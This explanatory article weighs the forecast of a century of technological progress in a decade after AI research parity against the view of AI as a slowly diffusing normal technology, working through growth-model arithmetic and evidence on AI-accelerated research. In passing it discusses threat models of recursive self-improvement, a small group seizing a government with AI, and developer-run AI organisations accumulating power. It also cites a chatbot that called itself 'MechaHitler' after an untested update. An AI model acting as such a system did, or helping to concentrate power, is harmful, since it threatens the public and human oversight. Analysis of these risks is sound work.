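# Can institutions and diffusion lags stop a century of progress in a decade?

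## What does each side claim, and where do they disagree?

Proponents of the "century in a decade" forecast expect that once AI systems can do the work of human researchers, ten years will bring as much technological progress as a hundred years would at the average pace of the last century. Proponents of a rival forecast see AI as another general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, that will be enormously important but slow to take effect. They think its big effects on the economy and daily life will take decades, because people, firms and laws change at their own pace however good the AI becomes.

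"Progress" can refer to any of three steps. Someone discovers something, someone turns the discovery into a product that works, and enough people use the product, and rearrange their affairs around it, for society to change. A promising molecule takes a long time to become an approved medicine, and an approved medicine takes some time to lower the death rate. Each step has its own speed, and the two forecasts are mostly about different steps.

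Both sides set out their arguments at length in the spring of 2025. On 11 March the research organisation Forethought published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped to found the effective altruism movement. In mid-April the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who had already written a sceptical book, *AI Snake Oil*.

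The disagreement between the two pairs takes some reconstructing, because the April essay is not an answer to the March paper. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their aim as "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition", and they decline to go through opposing arguments point by point. The rival they have discussed most since then is *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that came out two weeks before their essay. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, attributes the prediction of a compressed century to the heads of AI companies and links to an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. MacAskill and Moorhouse were mainly arguing with people who think that everything depends on whether AI shares human goals.

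### The claim about discovery

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress is "more likely than not" in the decade after research parity, the point at which AI systems together can do almost all the thinking that human researchers do. Their forecast assumes that the world reaches parity and that developers keep scaling up their systems without a collective agreement to slow down. They argue that the human research workforce grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort (the research-relevant thinking of all running AI systems, measured in equivalent human researchers) multiplies every year. Once AI does a large share of the research, the total grows at something like AI's rate. A software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software without needing extra hardware, would speed up progress further. They give such a loop roughly even odds, and the forecast does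 not depend on it.

"More likely than not" applies only if both conditions hold. Someone who gives parity by 2045 a 50% chance could accept the whole argument and still give a compressed century by 2055 only slightly more than a 25% chance.

The expected date of parity has moved a little since publication. In their March 2025 PDF, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought it fairly likely that AI would match the best human researchers "within the coming years". On Forethought's site, the same sentence now reads "within the coming decade or two". Both versions also contain a looser statement that parity will probably come within two decades, so the edit looks more like a correction for consistency than a change of view. It does not affect the main claim, because the ten years start at parity, whenever that is.

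Two further details make the claim easier to satisfy than it sounds. MacAskill and Moorhouse define "technological progress" broadly enough to include scientific breakthroughs and "other intellectual advances" as well as machines. They also expect progress to be uneven, with mathematics, computer science and computational biology advancing much faster than particle physics and drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments. So a decade that transformed mathematics but left most hospitals unchanged could in principle qualify.

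The condition about slowing down is the vaguest part. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill gave what he saw as the best reasons to doubt the forecast. A truly human-level AI scientist might be a long way off. Or the world might hold AI back, perhaps through "1,000 small cuts" such as environmental restrictions rather than a grand moratorium. He pointed to human cloning, which countries have refrained from without a world government forbidding it. He expected such resistance to delay the acceleration rather than cancel it, with pressure building up like water behind a dam.

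MacAskill and Moorhouse do not settle whether many small, separate restrictions count as a collective agreement to slow down. If they do, the forecast does not apply to a world that regulates AI heavily for ordinary reasons, and much of the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor goes away. If they don't, the forecast has to hold despite the kind of friction that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

### Asymmetric acceleration

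MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a century of progress in a decade by asking readers to imagine that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened by 1935. In this timeline, the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which actually lasted thirteen days, takes 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

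The two authors point out that if everything sped up tenfold, including how fast people think and talk, history would take the same course in less time. The trouble comes from unequal speeds, which they call asymmetric acceleration. Technology speeds up, but human thinking, learning and negotiation mostly do not, and neither do institutions with fixed calendars. They compare this to living through the last century at its actual pace while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

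MacAskill and Moorhouse give the FDA, the American drug regulator, as an example of a fixed calendar. They note that it held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because it has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. If progress were ten times faster than usual, ten months' worth of developments would happen during a month's wait.

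MacAskill expects the lag to be worst in government. He told 80,000 Hours that companies might move from human to AI management fairly quickly, while concerns over procurement and data privacy would slow officials down. Slow adoption might protect everyone if it were equally slow everywhere, but this gap would leave governments supervising companies that adopt AI faster than they do.

In this paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat slow institutions as a danger, because they expect the technology to outrun institutions rather than be stopped by them. They base much of their case for early preparation on this expectation. Kapoor and colleagues write that people who predict a compressed century often ignore organisational and regulatory bottlenecks. That complaint may be fair to AI executives, but it is rather unfair to MacAskill and Moorhouse.

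### The claim about use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods and capabilities. Innovation is the building of products and applications from those methods. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use one. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads and deepens, and it may require changes to firms, norms and laws. In the legal profession, for example, a large language model is the invention, and a tool that drafts filings is an innovation. A lawyer who starts using the tool has adopted it. Diffusion is well advanced only when firms have changed how they train and bill because of it and courts have settled what they will accept.

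Each stage has what Narayanan and Kapoor call speed limits, meaning anything that caps its pace. Building products and using them also depend on each other, because developers learn from users what a product needs, and people use it more as it improves. This loop took several decades with electricity, computers and the internet, and they expect the same of AI. They think this would be true "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because they think benefits and harms arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than when developers create it.

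They present this as a median outcome and attach no probabilities. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep rising indefinitely, and they don't claim to see past the world of advanced AI that they sketch. They also leave out military AI, which is quite a large omission given how much of the 1925 thought experiment concerns nuclear weapons.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor corrected two misreadings of their thesis. First, "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They cited AI companions and the harms of flattering chatbots as social effects that surprised most observers. Second, a new model should not change anyone's mind about the thesis. Some readers had become more sympathetic to it after finding OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, which Narayanan and Kapoor called strange because they had never predicted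 that capabilities would plateau. They added that a breakthrough announced tomorrow would be no reason to doubt the thesis either.

That is consistent, but it means that only evidence about use can count for or against them, not the benchmark scores and new releases that make up most of the evidence people argue over. They also describe their core thesis as almost tautological, but it contains two separate claims. The first is that a long causal chain runs from capability to social impact, which MacAskill and Moorhouse could accept without changing their argument. The second is that this process takes decades, which is a substantive prediction that could turn out false.

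Narayanan and Kapoor think slow change gives people and governments many points at which to intervene before harm is done. They don't welcome every delay, though. The guide mentions that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, at enormous cost. Kapoor and colleagues likewise say that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want time and list ways to slow the explosion, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of that time to come without anyone having to arrange it.

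### Could both be right?

Both sides could be largely right. Suppose that AI reaches research parity in 2035, and by 2045 AI researchers have produced a century's worth of theorems, materials, chip designs and candidate drugs. Hospitals, builders and ministries have adopted only a small part of this work by then, and are still absorbing the rest in 2080. MacAskill and Moorhouse would have been right about discovery, and Narayanan and Kapoor about its effects. MacAskill himself describes something close to this. He told 80,000 Hours that AI might invent thousands of remarkable drugs, which would still have to go through human trials and regulatory approval. He also said that new political and moral ideas might spread so slowly that their effect would be greatly reduced.

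The two positions don't fit together quite that neatly, because Narayanan and Kapoor use "invention" to mean new AI methods. When they allow for arbitrarily fast invention, they are not conceding fast progress in science, such as the new medicines, materials or economic theories that MacAskill and Moorhouse want AI to discover.

The argument also doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement (AI that improves its own design), which is a large part of the wider debate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think their case holds without it. Narayanan and Kapoor think external bottlenecks would remain even if it happened, though they acknowledge in a footnote to the September guide that they are more likely to be wrong if it does.

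One disagreement is over how much of the next century's knowledge could be gained without slow real-world experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that making new discoveries will probably require experiments on people or organisations, from drug tests to economic policy, and that societies will not and should not let AI developers scale these up rapidly. MacAskill accepts part of this, saying that an ideal trial of how early diet affects lifespan would take 70 years. But he and Moorhouse think that reasoning, simulation and the re-use of existing data could advance enough fields far enough to make up a century's worth of progress overall.

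The two sides also disagree about how many people must use AI before it has large effects. Narayanan and Kapoor judge impact by how many people use a capability, for how long and for what, which is sensible if the effects come from millions of workplaces changing their habits. Many of the effects that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse don't require wide use, just as the atomic bomb changed world politics when only the United States had it. A small group could use AI to seize a government. A few firms could run automated factories that build more factories without waiting for anyone else to reorganise, although MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a gradual start because humans would have to help build the first capable robots.

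Narayanan and Kapoor reply that, at least for civilian uses, organisations give a system consequential decisions only after it has proved itself on lesser ones. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* counters with the example of Grok, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update, went offline briefly and came back to millions of trusting users. The example shows how little caution one company can get away with. It is weaker evidence about high-stakes tasks, such as those in hospitals or power stations, and Narayanan and Kapoor limit their strongest claims about slow diffusion to such tasks.

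In their own essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against building "AI organizations", large systems of agents that a developer controls and runs in parallel with traditional organisations, because doing so could give AI the kind of power they hope to withhold from it. The warning is awkward for their argument because such an organisation would not have to wait for existing companies to change how they work. They advise developers to integrate AI into existing organisations instead, but a developer in a hurry can ignore that advice.

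## How could AI research labour yield a century of progress in ten years?

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast on two growth rates. The world's effective number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, doubling roughly every eighteen years. In early 2025, they estimated that AI research effort was growing 25-fold a year, doubling about every eleven weeks. Once AI research effort matches human effort, the combined total grows at close to AI's rate.

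### How fast does AI research effort grow?

The 25-fold figure in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency multiplied by 2.5-fold yearly growth in the hardware available for running models. Efficiency here means how many AI workers of a given ability the same chips can run. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer the tenfold gain mainly from prices. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 to process a million tokens (fragments of words) with GPT-3.5, and less than three years later a better model cost about four cents for the same number of tokens.

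Later data suggest that neither number was too high. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. In its *AI chip production* data, total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A November 2026 entry in its *Data Insights* estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. So 2.5 looks about right for raw computing power and low for the work that newer chips can do. But multiplying 4.6 by ten would count better chips twice, because they are one of the reasons prices fell.

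The forecast doesn't depend on 25-fold annual growth continuing. In their conservative case, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that power shortages stop training runs from growing just as AI reaches parity, and that no software feedback loop occurs. Better algorithms still make AI 2.5 times more efficient each year, and the hardware for running it doubles, so growth is fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. The paper later gives this figure as "ten billion-fold", which looks like a slip and overstates the safety margin a thousandfold. In the aggressive case, a feedback loop keeps growth at 25-fold a year throughout.

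The hardware assumption can fairly be called "conservative", but that label is more debatable for the algorithmic assumption. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect estimates of yearly algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold for small training runs to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. MacAskill and Moorhouse have also added a caveat to the web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that scaling might quite plausibly start to produce less and less impressive improvements.

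### From effort to progress

To turn effort into progress, they use an idea production function, a formula from growth economics that links research effort to the rate of technological progress. The Stanford economist Charles Jones introduced this type in 1995:

dA/dt = θ · S^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, S is research effort, θ is a constant, and dA/dt is the speed at which technology improves. The exponents λ and β represent two kinds of diminishing returns. When λ is below 1, researchers duplicate each other's work ("stepping on toes"), so doubling their number less than doubles the speed. At the paper's value of 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers improve technology about thirty times as fast. When β is above 0, ideas get harder to find because people find the easy ones first ("fishing out"). At the paper's value of 2.4, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate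 from a given research effort by about four-fifths.

MacAskill and Moorhouse take both values from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the American economy between 1930 and 2015. In that work, technology means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. With research effort growing 4% a year, the formula gives productivity growth of 1.25% a year, so a century of progress multiplies productivity by about three and a half.

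They estimate that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over the decade, roughly doubling every year, to produce a century of progress. The conservative case would bring more than 300 years' worth.

The formula has an exact solution, which makes it easy to vary the assumptions. Suppose research effort has been growing steadily at rate n, and after parity grows at rate m for T years. The decade then brings as much progress as this many ordinary years:

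equivalent years = ln[1 + (n/m)(e^(λmT) − 1)] / (λn)

The figures below are this reference's own calculations from it. With n = 0.04, T = 10 and fivefold yearly growth (m = ln 5 = 1.61), the decade brings about 310 years of progress if λ is 1, 279 if it is 0.75, 218 if it is 0.5 and 117 if it is 0.3. β cancels out because fishing out slows the ordinary century as much as the AI decade.

At λ = 0.75 this is slightly less than the paper's "more than 300". The gap seems to come from the arithmetic. Running the model in one-year steps reproduces the paper's fifty-fold rise in productivity, while smooth growth gives about thirty-three-fold. Smooth growth changes the threshold more, raising the increase in effort needed for a century of progress from 600-fold to about 2,700-fold. Neither correction matters much, because effort rises ten-million-fold even in the conservative case.

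A larger doubt, noted in a footnote in the paper, is whether models become more efficient to run as quickly as they become more efficient to train. If running efficiency improved only with the square root of training efficiency, growth in the conservative case would fall from fivefold to about 3.2-fold a year, which would still bring about 176 years of progress.

λ is harder to estimate for AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research suggesting that about half of the apparent crowding among human researchers comes from the falling ability of new recruits, which wouldn't affect copies of a good model. But a million copies of one model may well have the same idea more often than a million different people do. We can't settle this with estimates from human history, and those estimates come from a period in which effort grew by a factor of about twenty, not ten million.

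The paper also describes a more pessimistic version of the model, in which progress depends on the logarithm of research effort because researchers soon run out of work they can do in parallel. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then speeds up progress only a little more than tenfold, even if new ideas don't get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that in this version "the case no longer seems clear".

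### How far can thinking replace everything else?

So far S has included only thinking. Research also needs laboratories, materials, technicians and time on machines, so MacAskill and Moorhouse require ten times as much AI effort as in their basic model. They round the basic requirement up to 1,000-fold, which brings the total to 10,000-fold.

The calculation, explained in a footnote, gives thinking a 70% weight in research effort and physical inputs a 30% weight, roughly matching the shares of labour and other costs in research spending. Research effort is then S = C^0.7 · P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical inputs. If P keeps growing at 4% a year, S grows at the weighted average of that rate and the growth rate of C. With equal weights, m falls from 1.61 to 0.82. The table gives the equivalent years of progress in the conservative decade.

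| λ | Thinking only | 30% physical | 50% physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 201 | 131 |
| 0.75 | 279 | 173 | 107 |
| 0.5 | 218 | 122 | 69 |
| 0.3 | 117 | 59 | 35 |

The paper's weights still yield a century of progress in ten years unless λ is very low. But the tenfold margin can't account for physical inputs, because they change the exponent, so their effect grows with the size of the acceleration. At λ = 0.75, giving physical inputs 30% of the weight raises the thinking needed for a century of progress about 25-fold, to nearly 70,000 times the starting level. Giving them half the weight raises it more than 1,800-fold, to about five million times the starting level.

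Even this formula makes the optimistic assumption that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 in the formula above. If σ is 0, the inputs have to be used in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis, and extra thinking adds almost nothing. Research effort then grows at 4% a year regardless of AI, so ten years bring ten years of progress.

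MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to expect more flexibility than that. AI researchers could use simulations and old data, and could also spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. Physical inputs probably wouldn't keep growing at 4%, since anyone with a surplus of brilliant ideas would have a strong incentive to build more laboratories. These are good reasons to think σ is above 0, but they don't show that it is as high as 1.

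Direct evidence is thin even for AI research, where the main physical input is computer chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how far thinking can replace computing power in that field, using two models that give opposite results. The two inputs are strong substitutes in the first model, but σ is about zero in the second, which allows for experiments having to grow along with the largest AI systems, so thinking can hardly replace computing power at all. If the answer is this uncertain for such a digital field, it would be rash to base a forecast for all of science on any one value of σ.

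### What if AI does most of the research, but not all of it?

The formula also treats research effort as a single quantity that anyone can supply in greater or smaller amounts. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It seems more likely that research consists of many different tasks, and that being unable to do one of them holds up the rest.

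Growth economists call such tasks weak links. The best-known example is the Challenger space shuttle, which a failed rubber seal destroyed although most of its other parts worked. Jones, whose formula MacAskill and Moorhouse use, is now the leading advocate of the argument that weak links limit growth. He restated it most recently in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in the summer of 2026. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the journal's managing editor, Jones fully expects AI to keep improving rapidly, but notes that American growth has stayed near 2% a year even though a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also applies the idea to research. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people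 still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) quantifies this using an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks but could never do the other 5%, output would rise by a factor of only 3.6. After that, it would grow no faster than people improved at the remaining 5%.

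A similar calculation for research shows how much it matters that parity means AI can do "almost all" of researchers' thinking rather than all of it. Suppose AI does 95% of research tasks instantly and without limit, and λ stays at 0.75. If human researchers divide their time as before, effort rises 3.6-fold and the decade produces about 22 years of progress. If they all move to the remaining 5% of tasks, effort rises 72-fold and the decade produces about 76 years of progress. If tasks are also easier to substitute, with σ at the 0.61 that Tadepalli uses for AI research, the figure is about 157 years. These are also this reference's own calculations. The few tasks left to humans could therefore keep progress well short of a century or hardly matter, depending on quantities that nobody has measured well.

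The paper's definition of parity also has a gap. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI reaches parity when it contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. If weak links limit research, AI could reach parity and then add little more.

Their point that fast-moving fields can make up for slow ones is reasonable for separate fields, but it doesn't help within a project, where better molecular design can't make up for a missing safety test. It also fits awkwardly with a model that measures progress by productivity across the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti calculate that making all software free and unlimited would raise output by about 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less at their preferred value.

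The people who expect explosive growth mostly accept that weak links exist but dispute how long they will last. In the fastest scenario of one version of the model, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's reply, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts at least 30% by then, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones assumes. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti treat new ideas as improving all tasks through one common stock, whereas firms would have a strong incentive to aim their inventions at whichever task was holding them up. The model also has no category for digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce.

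Jones and Tonetti's own simulations support Coey's objection. In the slower of the two, AI continues the historical pattern and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In the faster, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes go to infinity before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Both simulations have the same weak links, but they differ in how fast machines improve and take over tasks. The historical evidence on that speed is shaky. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic". For American business as a whole, halving ChatGPT's figures cuts their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

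### The software feedback loop

Weak links would also affect the software feedback loop. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on the same two exponents as before. Let A now stand for the quality of AI software, and suppose AI does all the research, so research effort rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Economists usually work with the ratio r = λ/β, which must exceed 1 for the loop to accelerate.

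For the economy as a whole, the paper's values give an r of about 0.3, which is far too low, but estimates for software are higher. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The group, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, takes an explosion seriously but calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They argue that sufficiently fast automation could in principle overcome the bottleneck created by hard-to-automate tasks, but acknowledge that data on which tasks will be hard to automate are lacking.

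Tadepalli's model of the feedback loop includes the weak links, the research tasks AI can't yet do. For acceleration to sustain itself, AI must quickly improve both the share of research tasks it can do and the amount of work it gets from each chip on tasks it can already do. Each has its own r, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide uncertainty, and acceleration sustains itself in 49% of simulations, very close to the even odds MacAskill and Moorhouse gave in 2025. Somewhat surprisingly, efficiency is a likelier obstacle in the model than the tasks AI can't do. But the estimate for the share of tasks relies on tests of software and research tasks, and the model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments or training, so 49% is probably too high.

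The loop doesn't seem to be self-sustaining yet. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for it to sustain itself, each one-point rise on an index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' reported gains gives an actual figure of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, although that figure has been rising.

They also warn that an acceleration might be narrow. AI could become far better at optimising algorithms, where it can check its own results quickly, without improving nearly as much at other work. In that case AI research effort would soar within AI companies and grow much more slowly in chemistry or medicine.

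Even a broad acceleration would increase only the supply of thinking. Suppose a feedback loop kept AI research effort growing 25-fold a year for the whole decade, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive case. At λ = 0.75, the decade would bring about 660 years of progress if thinking were the only input, and about 280 if physical inputs carried half the weight. It would still bring only ten years of progress if thinking and physical inputs had to be combined in fixed proportions.

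## Do experiments and the habits of science hold discovery back?

Drug trials come close to the fixed-proportions case. However promising a drug is, researchers have to give it to patients and wait for the results, and the next promising drug needs another group of patients. If much of science works like this, most of the new AI researchers would spend their time waiting to run experiments.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are "hard limits" on how quickly anyone can gain much of the most valuable knowledge, because it requires experiments on people and organisations that can harm society. A failed drug or economic policy, for example, hurts someone.

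Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the self-driving car. Better technology let developers test cars in more realistic conditions, and the resulting data improved the technology. This loop took more than two decades, because mistakes on the road are dangerous and developers could only expand each round of testing a little beyond the last. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, went through a similar loop by playing against itself, and became better at chess than any human in a few hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow loops even where safety isn't at stake, because much of what an organisation knows isn't written down and AI may have to learn it separately in each firm.

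The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies that AI has been slow to learn to drive because of its poor data efficiency (how much it learns from each example). A teenager can learn within months, and some drive tolerably well after only 10 to 20 hours of practice. The group sees no reason why AI's data efficiency should stay at its present level or stop improving once it reaches the human level. It makes the same point about social science. A sufficiently data-efficient system might learn a great deal about people from ChatGPT's few hundred million daily conversations, without running any experiments.

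This is a good answer to the claim that AI must always learn slowly, but learning to drive is different from showing that you drive safely. We let teenagers drive after so little practice partly because we already know roughly what to expect from them, and because a bad driver crashes only one car. A company that puts the same software into a million cars needs evidence about rare accidents, which takes a huge amount of driving to collect.

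In its reply, the AI Futures Project quotes the passage about drug testing but then discusses only driving and social knowledge. A more efficient learner might need fewer patients, but it would still have to wait a year to observe what a drug does after a year of use. A simulation or an early sign in the blood might predict the result, but researchers would first need trials to find out whether the prediction was reliable.

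### Does more research bring more progress?

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that publishing too many papers can slow science down. They cite *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, in which Chu and Evans analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. The data cover papers from 1960 to 2014, according to Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021). The proposed explanation is that researchers who can't keep up with new papers fall back on famous work, while the new papers crowd each other out. Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule out another explanation, which is that fields both grow and settle on a canon as they get older.

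In July 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's *Could AI slow science?* challenged the prediction of a century of progress in a decade, among other claims. The number of scientific papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they collected, stayed level or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox. In one survey, scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1980s about as important as those from the 1910s, despite enormous growth in funding and the number of researchers. Another analysis found that 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel prizes in 1970 were less than twenty years old, compared with only 50% in 2015.

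Narayanan and Kapoor admit that none of these measures is very good. One index of how "disruptive" papers are, for example, gives a low rating to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident that progress has slowed relative to the effort going into it than that it has slowed overall.

They compare AI tools for writing papers to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. If papers took less work to write, the good ones would be even harder to notice, and papers would probably contain more mistakes. Researchers had already found errors from the misuse of machine learning in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. AI could also keep bad theories in use longer by improving their predictions. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements very accurately by adding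 more and more small circles to their orbits. Even more accurate predictions would not have led them to discover that the Earth moves.

The paradox alone doesn't count against the forecast, because MacAskill and Moorhouse's model assumes much the same thing, that the world has needed ever more researchers to keep progress steady. They attribute this mostly to ideas getting harder to find. Narayanan and Kapoor think that explains at most part of the slowdown, since new fields such as genetics and computer science keep supplying easy problems. They give more weight to overcrowding and to careers that depend on publishing. If they are right, extra researchers get in one another's way more than MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, and λ should be lower than 0.75.

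But those are problems with human researchers. AI researchers could read every paper in a field and wouldn't need tenure. One reader of the essay objected that it assumes AI much like the language models of July 2025, whereas the people predicting a compressed century have very different systems in mind. I think that is mostly right, though AI may bring bad habits of its own. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* discusses later work by Evans and others, who found that scientists who use AI publish more and win promotion sooner, while AI-assisted research concentrates on a smaller set of topical questions. These findings are only correlations, and they concern people using AI as a tool, so they don't show whether a million AI researchers would concentrate on fewer questions in the same way.

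### Can fast fields make up for slow ones?

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that experiments will hold AI researchers back, but they give three reasons to expect a century of progress in a decade anyway.

One argument that experiments won't hold discovery back is that abundant thinking would get far more out of each experiment and replace some experiments with simulations. AI scientists could also direct people to run more experiments in parallel, until robots took over the work. AlphaFold is an encouraging precedent. It has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to produce what it did in one year. But they add that AlphaFold misses details essential to how drugs function, which laboratory work reveals. AlphaFold also learned from structures that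 people had spent decades working out by experiment, and most fields have no comparable collection.

They also expect AI researchers to have advantages no human has. An AI could work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes, or master many sciences and carry ideas between them. Einstein, they point out, reached general relativity through mathematics, physical understanding and thought experiments, without accumulating data. This is a reason to expect a lot from theory, though less when several theories fit the existing data and only a new experiment can decide between them. The most famous test of general relativity itself had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919.

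They also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest fields don't determine its speed. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, the world could get a century's worth from mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology.

The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends on how much each field counts, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give no weights. Suppose the fast fields account for half of ordinary progress and everything else continues at its usual speed. For the average to rise tenfold, the fast fields have to move 19 times as fast as normal. If they account for a fifth of ordinary progress, they have to move 46 times as fast, and if a twentieth, 181 times.

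The weights don't stay fixed either. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves note that a sector can shrink because it has become so productive, if people don't want much more of what it makes. American farming became so efficient that it now supplies less than 1% of GDP. The same could happen to mathematics, where the thousandth important theorem of the year could be worth much less than the first to anyone who isn't a mathematician. Mathematics could perhaps raise the average tenfold by itself if we count discoveries, but their model measures progress by productivity, which theorems raise only if they improve something that people make or do. Someone who mainly cares about living longer would give mathematics very little weight.

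### How fast are mathematics and AI research moving?

Progress in mathematics has been extraordinarily fast. In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of its mathematics test, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

New results are better evidence about discovery than tests whose answers are already known. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras,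 an internal Anthropic model found an operator with no such subspace, the company's researchers confirmed the result, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version. The argument could be checked without recruiting volunteers or waiting a year for results.

Narayanan and Kapoor would question whether solving problems is the same as progress. In *Could AI slow science?* they retell the mathematician William Thurston's account of proving so many of the main theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) that other people left the field, although plenty of interesting questions remained. They worry that AI could drive people out of many fields by solving the problems that give them a reason to learn the subject. A five-page counterexample is at least short enough for mathematicians to study, and a field that people have left could keep advancing if AI can do the next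 piece of research too. The loss would be in human understanding, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as the whole point of pure mathematics but accept may matter less in weather forecasting or making materials.

AI research is a more mixed case. It needs experiments, but they run on computer chips and put no patients at risk. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

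A doubling is far less than a tenfold acceleration, but there is still much of the work that AI can't do. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so AI was probably doing a smaller share of research as a whole.

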